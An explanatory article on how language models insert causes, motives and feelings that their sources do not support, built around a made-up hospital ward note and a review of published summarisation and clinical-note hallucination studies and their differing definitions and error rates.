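# How language models invent plausible reasons and intentions absent from their sources

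## What is an invented reason or intention?

An *invented explanation* is a cause, motive, purpose, feeling or responsible agent that a language model adds to a summary although the *source* (the text, transcript or recording being summarised) neither supports nor contradicts it. The addition usually fits the story, which makes it hard to notice, and it is occasionally true. Researchers treat such additions as one kind of "hallucination", a broader term for unsupported model output that also covers wrong dates, garbled names and made-up court cases.

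Take a made-up note from a hospital ward:

> Mr Hill asked for pain tablets at 9:00. A nurse spoke to him. He left the ward at 9:20. His bag was later missing.

And a summary of it:

> Frustrated by the delay, Mr Hill refused to wait and stormed out with his bag.

Only two details in the summary come from the note, that Mr Hill left and that he had a bag. The rest is not in the note, but the summary reads well, and a busy colleague would probably accept it.

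| Words in the summary | What they add | What the note contains |
|---|---|---|
| "Frustrated" | a feeling | nothing about his mood |
| "by" | a cause | no link between any two events |
| "the delay" | a presupposed event | two clock times, and no word on when the tablets came, or whether they did |
| "refused to wait" | a motive | his departure, with no sign that anyone asked him to wait |
| "stormed out" | a manner of leaving | "left" |
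| "with his bag" | an agent for the missing bag | a bag that was missing later, and nothing on who took it |

The note fits other stories just as well. Perhaps the nurse brought the tablets at 9:05 and told Mr Hill he could go home, and someone else took the bag. In that case the ward has a theft to investigate, but the summary gives no sign of it. The delay is the easiest of the six to miss, because the sentence presupposes it rather than asserting it, and a reader focused on Mr Hill's temper accepts it without noticing.

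The middle column of the table gives each addition's *gap type*, the kind of information the source leaves out and the summary fills in. The main types are cause, motive (or purpose), feeling, agent, identity and time. Others, such as manner, tend to appear alongside these, since a verb like "storm" expresses a mood as well as a movement.

Published lists of errors classify invented reasons and intentions differently. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models find errors in summaries of novels, has eight error types. One of them, "Causal Hallucination", covers unrelated events that a summary links, causes and effects that it swaps, and outcomes that it attributes to the wrong reason. A character's invented thoughts fall under another type, "Event Fabrication", along with actions that never happen in the book. Mr Hill's frustration and its supposed cause would therefore probably be classed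 separately, although three words of the summary connect them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) mentions unsupported causal relationships among the errors of summarising systems but has no class for motives. So a total from one of these schemes is seldom a count of invented explanations.

Some additions do more harm than others. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) describes a consultation summary that falsely reports vomiting. The error can lead to the wrong care if the report is about the patient, but probably changes nothing if it is about the patient's wife. Explanations matter more than most added details because they assign blame and credit. Writing that a man stormed out, rather than that he left, implies that he behaved badly. Explanations also set expectations about future conduct, so the next nurse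 to read the summary may prepare for a patient who will not wait.

### How a summary comes to have words of its own

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. Cossio points out that accuracy is not the direct aim of this procedure. The model produces a true sentence to the extent that the sentence is also likely.

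*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) compares two kinds of summary that such a program can produce. An extractive summary selects and arranges sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary rephrases it. An extractive summary of the ward note might consist of "He left the ward at 9:20", but it could not contain "stormed", because that word is not in the note. An abstractive summary needs verbs and connecting words that are not in the source, and each of them can introduce a claim that the source does not make. Alansari and Luqman therefore regard abstractive summaries as more prone to hallucination. An extractive summary can still mislead by omitting important information, even if every sentence it includes is accurate.

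### Faithful to the source, or true in the world

A text *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. The ward note entails that Mr Hill was on the ward shortly before 9:20, but not that he was frustrated, because the note could be true even if he was cheerful. *Faithfulness* means saying only what the source supports, and *factuality* means saying what is true in the world, whatever the source says. If Mr Hill really was furious that morning, calling him "frustrated" is factual but unfaithful to the note.

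The word "hallucination" first meant output that was unfaithful to its source. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term entered use in machine translation research, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying summarization took up a closely related idea, and many researchers later extended the word to any fluent statement that is false.

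For summaries, the reference point is *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span of one or more words that the input document does not support. Its running example is a BBC article about the politician Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for the London mayoral election. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions the office of mayor and names Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, but does not confirm that Khan had ever been mayor. Maynez and colleagues call this an *intrinsic* hallucination because the system built the error from material in the document. Another system called Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith". This is an *extrinsic* hallucination, one that ignores the source material, because the name Nigel does not appear in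 the article. The year "2016" is also extrinsic, since the article never gives the year of the election, but it is correct and the BBC journalist's own summary includes it.

Their definition does not count paraphrases or "any information that can be inferred from the document" as hallucinations. This exemption causes little trouble for names and years, but it matters a great deal in Mr Hill's case. Someone defending the summary could say that anyone can infer frustration from a man who asks for painkillers and leaves twenty minutes later, and researchers disagree about how far reasonable inference should go.

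Maynez and colleagues measured faithfulness and factuality separately in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, four written by machines and one by the journalist, and three trained annotators judged each summary. For the best of the four systems, 26.9% of the summaries were faithful. Adding those that were unfaithful but true raised the figure to 34.7%, so roughly nine in ten of that system's unfaithful summaries did not pass as true, under a strict standard that required all three annotators to find a summary factual. The journalists' summaries were no more faithful than the machines'. Of these, 76.9% contained something that the article did not support, mostly because the BBC uses these sentences to introduce an article and puts facts in them that the article does not repeat. The systems date from 2020 or earlier, so their error rates are no guide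 to current models, but the distinction between faithfulness and factuality is still useful.

The annotators could check whether an addition was true by looking it up in Wikipedia or searching the web. That works for an election year, but no reference work records whether Mr Hill was frustrated at 9:20, and often only the person the summary describes could say. For most invented explanations about private people, then, readers can in practice test only faithfulness.

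### One pair of terms, several meanings

Later writers kept the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their meanings. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the definitions that are now usual. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. If a source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds a remark about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic one.

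The two versions mostly agree, but they classify additions differently when these rearrange the source's material without contradicting it. For example, the bag and the departure are both in the note, and the summary joins them in the phrase "with his bag", which makes the phrase intrinsic in the sense of Maynez and colleagues. In the survey's sense it is extrinsic, because nothing in the note rules out that Mr Hill took the bag. The survey's sense suits invented explanations better because it depends on what a reader can establish from the source, not on where the model found its words. All six additions to the ward note are extrinsic in that sense.

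*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms differently again. It calls output an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one if the input fails to support it. Mr Hill's frustration therefore becomes intrinsic. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" in a test of this kind measures how often models make up facts about the world when they answer questions from memory, not how often they invent motives in summaries. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes more generally that differences between results on such tests partly reflect differences in definitions.

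An invented motive might not count as a hallucination under a definition recently proposed by Liu and colleagues. The evaluator first specifies a "reference world", the facts against which to judge the output, and then marks each claim true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. Liu and colleagues argue that claims nobody can evaluate should be marked unknown and not automatically treated as hallucinations. "Frustrated", in the sentence about Mr Hill, looks like a clear case of unknown. It would arguably be false if the ward note were a complete and authoritative description of events, as Liu and colleagues stipulate for the article in their news summary example, but hospital notes are never complete. An evaluator using this definition could therefore pass the sentence. This makes the definition a poor fit for records, where the worry is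 that a guess about something unknown becomes an entry on file.

### Three errors that look similar

Many summaries start from a transcript that speech-recognition software made from a recording. Suppose a nurse dictates "he wasn't waiting" and the software writes "he wouldn't wait". A summary with "Mr Hill refused to wait" then matches the transcript but not the recording. The refusal is false, but the summarising model did not invent it, and a reviewer who has only the transcript will find the summary well supported. Whether this counts as an invented explanation therefore depends on whether the recording or the transcript is treated as the source, and anyone who measures the problem has to decide that first.

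"No nurse spoke to Mr Hill" contradicts the second sentence of the note, so a reviewer can reject it by pointing to that sentence. No sentence in the note contradicts "frustrated", so to reject it the reviewer has to check that nothing in the whole source supports it. That is quick with four sentences and slow with an hour of conversation. Some false explanations are also contradictions. If the note had recorded that Mr Hill left only because the nurse sent him home, a summary that blamed his impatience would contradict it.

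A summary can be accurate and still omit something the reader needs. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, explain that omissions are hard to catch because, unlike hallucinations, they leave no words on the page to check. To detect omissions, the researchers replace one fact in the source with a plausible alternative ("three quarters of primary schools" becomes "two thirds"), keep the summary unchanged, and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without; in 24 pairs, the fact was the rationale for a decision. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.64 for the best text-only method. A simpler version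 that uses one replacement per fact scored between 0.71 and 0.78, but only about 0.6 after a correction for the model's sensitivity to rewording, so it partly detects phrasing.

An omission can also produce a false cause without a single false word. Delete one sentence from the ward note:

> Mr Hill asked for pain tablets at 9:00. He left the ward at 9:20. His bag was later missing.

Most readers will conclude that nobody attended to him and that he gave up. The three remaining sentences are all accurate, but the full note does not support that conclusion, because a nurse did speak to him. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect in news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they open an article. A model writes down what it understands from the preview alone and then from the whole article. The preview counts as misleading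 if it leaves out something critical that changes the apparent nature of the event, its causal relationships or its emotional tone. Li and colleagues kept only cases on which two different models agreed, and human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels. Half of the 6,000 previews are misleading by design, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They do show that a preview can mislead even when its wording is accurate. Li and colleagues found that the usual cause was missing background, similar to the omission of the nurse from the note.

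Reiter would call all of this hallucination, because he applies the term to any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if it is literally correct. That is sensible from the reader's side, since the false belief about Mr Hill is the same either way. But an editor would have to repair the two errors differently. She can delete "frustrated" with only the summary in front of her, but to put the nurse back she has to know that there was one.

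## When does a reasonable inference become a fabrication?

If an editor deletes "frustrated" from the summary of the ward note, someone may object that Mr Hill was obviously frustrated. Reviewers settle such arguments by choosing a standard. Under a *strict standard*, they reject reasonable inferences that the source does not state, and under a *lenient standard*, they accept them. The choice matters in practice, and an audit of three AI scribes (programs that write up medical consultations) tested different review instructions. Under either standard, reviewers accept what the source entails and reject what it contradicts. The standards differ on claims that the source neither entails nor contradicts, and these claims vary in kind.

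| Claim about Mr Hill | Relation to the ward note | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| He asked for medication before he left | entailed | accept | accept |
| He was in pain | strongly supported | reject | accept |
| He was frustrated | merely compatible | reject | reject in principle, often accept in practice |
| He never left the ward | contradicted | reject | reject |

Mr Hill's request for the tablets is good evidence that he was in pain, because a man with no pain probably wouldn't have asked. It isn't proof, since he may have wanted them for later. The note contains no such evidence that he was frustrated, because the nurse could have written the same four sentences about a man who went home content. A useful test is therefore whether the source would probably read differently if the claim were false.

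The test is harder to apply than it looks because a plausible story feels like evidence. Once a reader has imagined a delay, the departure at 9:20 seems to confirm it. A summary that states such a plausible conclusion as fact, on indirect evidence alone, contains a *circumstantial inference*.

### Additions that happen to be true

Even if Mr Hill really was furious, the note is no better evidence for "frustrated". Some researchers are more forgiving when the added detail is a public fact. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries of BBC articles by BART, a language model of that period. They labelled 15.54% as true but impossible to infer from the article, and 14.83% as unsupported and false. One article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and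 the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Cao and colleagues argue that the extra information helps readers.

The annotators searched online for each unsupported item and labelled it non-factual if they found no evidence for or against it. This rule is workable for claims about politicians, but it would make almost any claim about a person's private feelings count as non-factual.

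Cao and colleagues also trained a summariser with a penalty for items that their classifier judged false, but not for items that were merely unsupported. With a moderate penalty, the summariser added less than it did under ordinary training, and a larger share of what it added was classified as true. The share of items that did not appear in the article fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, while the share classified as true but unsupported rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. The total share classified as true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%.

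### One set of medical notes, two error rates

In medicine, changing the judging rules can cut a measured error rate by almost three quarters. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write notes from 100 anonymised doctor-patient transcripts in a range of specialties. The notes follow the SOAP format, which has sections for the patient's account (Subjective), the examination findings (Objective), the doctor's Assessment and the Plan. A language model then checked each claim against the transcript. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when claims were judged literally and 9.1% when clinical inference was accepted. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells AI software for clinical documentation and has a commercial interest in the lower figure.

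They sort claims into five tiers:

| Tier | In the transcript | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | headache | supported |
| 2. Paraphrase, or brand and generic names of one drug | pain after every meal; Glucophage | postprandial pain; metformin | supported |
| 3. Inference | burning upper-abdominal pain, antacid use | likely peptic ulcer disease | supported |
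| 4. Speculated overreach | no family history | family history of diabetes | hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | patient denies alcohol | an alcohol-related claim | hallucinated |

The boundary between tiers 3 and 4 is the difficult one, and the scheme defines it vaguely. The table's example of overreach is actually a contradiction, since the patient has denied any family history. Vachhani and colleagues describe overreach as information with no inferential basis at all. But Mr Hill's frustration has a little basis, because people do get frustrated in hospitals, so a judge could place it in either tier.

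The literal judge was unreasonably strict. It had instructions to reject whatever the speakers had not directly stated, and it rejected "emesis" because the conversation contained only the word "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. Zestril is lisinopril, so using the generic name requires no inference about the patient. Some of the 35.2% is therefore a failure to recognise synonyms, and Vachhani and colleagues do not report how much. As a result, the fall to 9.1% does not measure how much legitimate inference a strict standard would reject.

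The researchers gave the lenient judge rewritten instructions and entries from medical reference works, including SNOMED CT (a catalogue of clinical terms) and ICD-10 (a classification of diseases). Because they made both changes at once, nobody can tell which mattered more. The judge had to look for a direct mention, then a synonym, then a reasonable inference before it could call a claim hallucinated. It still had to reject contradictions, drugs and doses with no equivalent in the transcript, unmentioned tests, and diagnoses that did not fit the symptoms.

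Its average is close to the human average, but two reviewers can each reject about one claim in ten and still disagree about which claims to reject. Vachhani and colleagues do not report a claim-by-claim comparison with the annotators.

In their worked example, a patient has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a breath test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The lenient judge accepts a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never names. It accepts a plan to avoid penicillin-type antibiotics because of the patient's allergy, although the doctor never mentions antibiotics. It also accepts "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor did not say this either. Even if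 the referral is good practice, a reader of the note will think it was the doctor's own plan.

The rule on purposes is even looser. The judge must treat a claim as supported if it reflects "a plan goal or intention consistent with a described treatment action". This is a weak requirement, because one treatment can serve several purposes. Suppose a doctor had prescribed Mr Hill a mild sedative. "To help him sleep" and "to control his agitation" are both consistent with the prescription. The judge would accept either one, and staff on his next ward could then read that he had been agitated.

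Vachhani and colleagues maintain that leniency does not let real fabrications through. Their examples are two claims that both judges reject, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the sample note printed with the example. That note does contain a "15 pack-year" smoking history, although the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for one year, so the note adds that he smoked about a pack a day. The phrase looks like routine translation into medical vocabulary, and a reviewer told to accept such translations could easily miss the added quantity.

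### A diagnosis and a motive

The argument for treating inferences leniently is that a medical note is supposed to include the doctor's interpretation. When a patient describes burning after meals, the next clinician needs to know what the doctor makes of it. Vachhani and colleagues warn that developers who train a system against a literal score may teach it to leave out such judgements. Its notes would then be faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete.

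The argument for strictness is that someone who later reads the note without the recording cannot tell observations from inferences, because they look the same on the page. If another program then summarises the note, the inference becomes part of the source, and the new summary will look fully supported when it is checked against the note.

Leniency works fairly well for the peptic ulcer. Doctors have agreed criteria for the diagnosis, and further tests can confirm or undermine it. The doctor who examined the patient can correct the draft, and readers can expect a judgement under the heading "Assessment". The strict objection still has some force, because the example in the table of tiers has "likely" peptic ulcer disease, while the printed note has "Peptic ulcer disease" with no qualifier, before any test results are back. Restoring the word "likely" would answer most of this objection.

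The claim that Mr Hill was frustrated has none of these safeguards. There are no agreed criteria for inferring a mood from a request and a departure, and no later test will show whether the claim was right. The summary has no heading that marks guesses about feelings, and Mr Hill may never read it. The nurse who watched him leave could reasonably have written "seemed frustrated", because she saw his face and heard his voice. The model has only her four sentences. Professionals interpret what they see, which is a reason to trust the nurse's inference but not the model's.

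Strictness also does less harm in this case, because a note is about as useful without a guess about Mr Hill's mood, whereas it would be much less useful without a diagnosis. The next nurse can learn what happened from "He left the ward at 9:20", and if the reason matters, she can see from "reason not recorded" that she needs to ask.

An inferred diagnosis or motive can be reasonable or fabricated, depending on the evidence for that particular claim. If the note had recorded Mr Hill saying "I've waited long enough", that would be strong evidence that he was frustrated, and a model can propose a diagnosis on thinner evidence than that. Motives are the greater worry because a summary can include one with almost no evidence and still sound sensible.

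### How benchmarks draw the line

Anyone who builds a hallucination test has to turn this argument into instructions. *LongNovel* has a class for causal hallucinations, but the instructions in its appendices narrow it considerably. The rules for human annotators exempt "simplification of motives", reasonable inference and smoothed tone. Both these rules and the prompts for model judges exempt any cause the summary gives, whether direct, indirect or root.

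The exemption for causes probably covers any cause that the novel itself provides, since a literal reading would eliminate this class of error altogether. If a war in a novel has both an immediate trigger and an old grievance behind it, a summary may name either. Links between unrelated events still count as errors, but the exemptions also cover some links that the novel never states. Human annotators may accept a causal link if the context has "logical coherence", while the standard in one model prompt is "high logical necessity". The model judges score each summary from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher counts as free of hallucination, even though over-inference is allowed at 4 and simplified causality at 3.

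The annotators' rules are stricter about feelings than about other inferences, as two of their examples show. In the first, a commander's wounds are healing, snow has halted his army, and a character warns that its morale will peak in spring. The summary adds that he is expected to march south in the spring, which the rules allow as a reasonable inference. In the second, a character called Bixie sneers that an official who once framed his father has got what he deserved. The summary says Bixie feels satisfied at having avenged his father, which the rules reject as an invented feeling. Many readers would find Bixie's satisfaction at least as well supported as the march. The same rules would reject "frustrated" in Mr Hill's summary, but might allow "by the delay" if an annotator found the link logical.

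The two annotators who checked a sample of *LongNovel* agreed perfectly on its 23 causal hallucinations. They compared each faulty summary with a clean counterpart, a method the researchers chose partly to filter out ambiguous or subjective cases. The causal errors that the researchers planted are also far from subtle. Under the instructions, each error either reverses a cause and its effect or links unrelated events, for example by claiming that one person's purchase of flowers caused another to invite a third to dinner. The perfect agreement is therefore poor evidence that people would agree about a plausible invented cause like the delay on the ward.

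*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives borderline cases separate labels. Eleven annotators marked unsupported passages in 660 summaries by ten language models. They labeled an addition "benign" if it was clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or logic made it acceptable to a reader, and "unwanted" if it was clearly a hallucination and none of these made it acceptable. They labeled it "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about whether it was a hallucination.

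Annotators agreed less when the borderline labels were included. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.748 for summaries labeled either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when Bao and colleagues added the benign cases and counted them as consistent, and to 0.58 when they included "questionable" as a third category. These scores came after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

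Some of the published examples are hard to reconcile. One source gives the credits of *Finding Dory* without saying that it is a film. A summary that calls it a film counts as benign, because general knowledge fills the gap. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases, "including in all provinces of China", as of 22 February 2020. A summary that calls them cases of "the disease" counts as unwanted because the annotators could not infer this with certainty, although general knowledge would have filled that gap too.

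The choice of labels also changes which model looks best. GPT-4o had the lowest rate if only unwanted additions counted, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest if all three kinds did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 49.18% to 83.61%, moving it from fourth place to joint seventh, because many of its summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition. The summaries stayed the same, and only the counting rule changed. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary summaries, because these are 2024 models and Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed. Mr Hill's frustration could plausibly receive any of the three labels.

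Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an evaluator must specify the reference world, how much of it the model could see, and a "conflict policy", which settles which source prevails when two disagree. In their news example, the article is the only authority, and outside knowledge cannot override it. The two judges in the Augnito study used different references. The literal judge relied on the transcript alone, while the lenient one also drew on general medical knowledge. Their figures of 35.2% and 9.1% therefore measure different things about the same notes. Liu and colleagues do not choose between strict and lenient standards, so a hospital using their definition still has to pick one. They also concede that conflict policies may be subjective.

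They also distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". A hedged claim falls outside their definition unless it is specific enough to be wrong, as "70% likely" would be, so "Mr Hill may have been frustrated" would fall outside it. A strict reviewer might welcome that wording because the next nurse can see that it is a guess. But the ward note gives no more reason to mention frustration than relief, and a summary that mentions only frustration still leads her to expect a difficult patient.

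## Which gaps do models fill most often?

Researchers have classified summarising errors in most detail for fiction, where models misreport actions, events and characters' circumstances more often than causes or feelings. Errors about causes make up 10% to 14% of all errors in the three studies below that count them separately. None of the studies below separately counts errors about motives or about who was responsible, so their totals don't show how common either is.

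The main error counts cover models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of error than for estimating how often summaries contain errors today.

### Actions, feelings and causes in fiction

Stories are useful for studying invented explanations because they are largely about what people do and why, and writers often leave the reasons unstated. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 25 short stories from nine experienced writers. None of the stories had appeared online, so the models could not have learned their plots from summaries in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama-2-70B summarised each story in roughly 400 to 500 words, and the writers judged the summaries of their own stories. Seven of the nine also highlighted the faulty passages, giving detailed markings for 69 summaries.

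The writers marked 104 passages as unfaithful and put each in one of five classes. Each class has a question that the summary answers wrongly:

| Class | Question | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama-2-70B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What did X do? | 5 | 6 | 28 | 39 |
| Feeling | How did X react? What was X thinking? | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 |
| Character | Who is X? | 2 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Causation | Why did Y happen? What was the result? | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
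| Setting | Where or when did it happen? | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| All | | 16 | 26 | 62 | 104 |

Actions are the largest category mainly because of Llama, which produced 62 of the 104 passages. Llama could not process the 15 longer stories whole, so the researchers had it summarise each one in pieces and then summarise those summaries. They think this explains why it often merged two characters or split one in two. In the 42 passages from GPT-4 and Claude, feelings are the most common category with 13, followed by causes and actions with 11 each. Feelings and causes together make up 57% of these two models' errors, compared with 23% of Llama's.

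Once a model can keep track of who did what, more of its remaining errors may concern why people acted and how they felt. But the numbers are too small to establish this, and Claude made nine of the 11 errors about causes.

The scheme has no single category for motives. They can fall under "What was X thinking?" or "Why did Y happen?", and some are classed as actions. In one story, the narrator dies on a summit, which the text conveys with the line "The cold settled into me". In the model's summary, the narrator decides to stay there. This counts as an action error, although the model also invented a decision. When three researchers sorted a sample of 60 errors, their agreement was only 0.51 out of a possible 1.

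The writers marked another 104 passages as unsupported analysis, meaning interpretations that the story does not support. The table excludes these passages, but some may contain invented motives. Another narrator says he wants a "small, normal life" and has met a woman who loves travelling and who he thinks is just like him. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life. The only evidence that she wants this is the narrator's opinion of her, and he is unreliable even about himself. A writer could reasonably class this invented desire as an error of feeling, character or analysis.

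Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, studied summaries of whole books, nearly all of them novels. They hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent titles. Five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus) wrote the summaries, and GPT-4 split these into 3,158 separate claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. Kim and colleagues then sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject, after setting aside 42 that were unclear:

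- the state of a character or relationship: 38.6%
- events: 31.5%
- causes and effects: 11.2%
- high-level claims, such as how the narrative is organised: 11.2%
- introspection, meaning characters' thoughts and feelings: 7.5%

Here causes come ahead of feelings, the reverse of the order in *Reading Subtext*. Part of the difference probably comes from how the claims were labeled. For example, one claim labeled "state" is that the character Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business. The reader objected that the father actually bribes people to get Roman his dream job. The claim is also about what drives Roman, so another researcher might have labeled it "introspection" or "cause".

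The 11.2% for causes may be too low. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep the causal context of each claim where possible, so an event and its reason often appear in the same claim. If the event is right and the reason is invented, the natural label is "partly supported", and the breakdown by subject leaves out claims with that label. Every model's summaries had more partly supported claims than unfaithful ones. In Claude 3 Opus's summaries, 6.65% of claims were partly supported and 2.1% were unfaithful.

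Neither fiction study separates additions from contradictions. *FABLES* includes a clear addition, a summary in which one character admires another, which the reader said no part of the book shows. But in its example of a causal error, the summary says a man becomes a murder suspect "due to the meticulous nature of the murders", when the book's reason is his abuse of a former girlfriend. This error contradicts the source, so it is not strictly an invented explanation. The shares for causes and feelings therefore include an unknown number of misreadings.

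### Causes in consultation notes

Doctors' notes describe feelings less often than novels do, but they often need to give causes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments on transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations, mostly to compare prompts and workflows for GPT-4. The experiments produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

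Hallucinations appeared in 191 sentences, or 1.47% of the total. Of these, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 were contextual errors and 20 (about 10%) concerned causality. The doctors judged 84 of the 191 to be major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The prompts probably affected the share for causality. One told GPT-4 not to give causes for medical conditions unless the physician had specified them, and several others restricted it to what the speakers had mentioned. A hospital that simply asks for a summary might see more invented causes. The mix also depends on which experiments the researchers ran. One experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total.

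There is no class for feelings or motives, so if a note said a patient had stopped taking her tablets out of fear when she had given no reason, one doctor might call it a fabrication and another a causality error.

The kind of text matters at least as much as the labels. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examines summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 44.74% of hallucinations, and naming the wrong vessel as reopened accounted for 30.70%. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up these details because the reports repeat sides and vessel names so often. Such reports give a model little occasion to write about anyone's motives, so finding few invented motives would not show that the model avoids inventing them.

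### A share of errors, of sentences or of summaries

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting such studies. Differences between models and texts account for some of that range, and so does the unit used to calculate the rate.

Suppose two systems each summarise ten ward notes, writing ten sentences per note and making at most one error per sentence. The old system makes 20 errors. Four of them are invented causes, all in the same summary. The new system makes five errors, but three are invented causes, each in a different summary.

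| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of all kinds | 20 | 5 |
| Invented causes | 4 | 3 |
| Invented causes as a share of errors | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sentences with an invented cause | 4% | 3% |
| Share of summaries with an invented cause | 10% | 30% |

The new system invents fewer causes, but invented causes make up three times the share of its errors because it has largely stopped making other mistakes. The share of summaries with an invented cause has also tripled, because the three causes are spread across more summaries. A nurse who reads one summary per patient would care most about the last row, while someone deciding which kind of error to work on next might prefer the share of errors.

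The real studies show the same effect. In *FABLES*, readers judged 247 of 3,158 claims (about 8%) unfaithful. Yet only four of the 130 summaries consisted entirely of faithful claims, because a typical summary had about two dozen claims. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, 20 sentences contained causality hallucinations. These were 10% of the hallucinated sentences but only 0.15% of all sentences. Even if each came from a different note, fewer than 5% of the notes would contain one.

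These percentages don't give the chance that a particular "because" is wrong, since calculating that would also require counting the correct causal statements. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 statements about events, ten of them wrong, and ten statements about causes, five of them wrong. Causes make up only a third of the errors, but half of the causes are wrong, compared with a tenth of the events. Summaries of stories probably contain more events than causes, so statements about causes could be wrong more often than statements about events, even though causes account for a low share of the errors in the two fiction studies.

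### Guesses about who is whose child

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), which introduced circumstantial inference as a class of error, reports the best-known figure for plausible additions, 38%. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller model, to summarise everyday conversations, some of them chats invented by linguists and others real spoken dialogues. Two linguists marked passages in the summaries that the dialogue did not support or that distorted it, and one of the researchers, also a linguist, sorted them.

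About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors across both models, compared with 1% for BART, an older model.

The published examples behind the 38% are guesses about family relationships, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models invent reasons. In one dialogue, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to collect Johnny, and she answers that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4 calls Johnny "their son", which is a good guess, though neither of them says so. In another, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron begins his reply with "Honey". The summary describes Peyton as his daughter. That guess is weaker, because Greg also calls Betsy "honey", and she seems to be his partner.

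Ferracane and colleagues explain such guesses with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so neither explains it, and a summary for outsiders has to fill in that detail or leave it out. The researchers accept that filling it in can be reasonable in casual conversation, but add that it would matter more if a model inferred diabetes from a patient's remarks about blood sugar.

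Invented causes may also be classed as "logical errors", the scheme's category for events in the wrong order, failures of common sense and misleading omissions. Logical errors made up about 17% of the newer models' errors and more than half of the older models' errors.

As in the made-up example, guesses can become a larger share of errors without becoming more numerous, but that cannot fully explain the contrast between 1% and 38%. For the numbers of guesses to match, BART would have needed 38 times as many errors as the two newer models. It actually produced inconsistent summaries more often than GPT-4 but less often than Alpaca.

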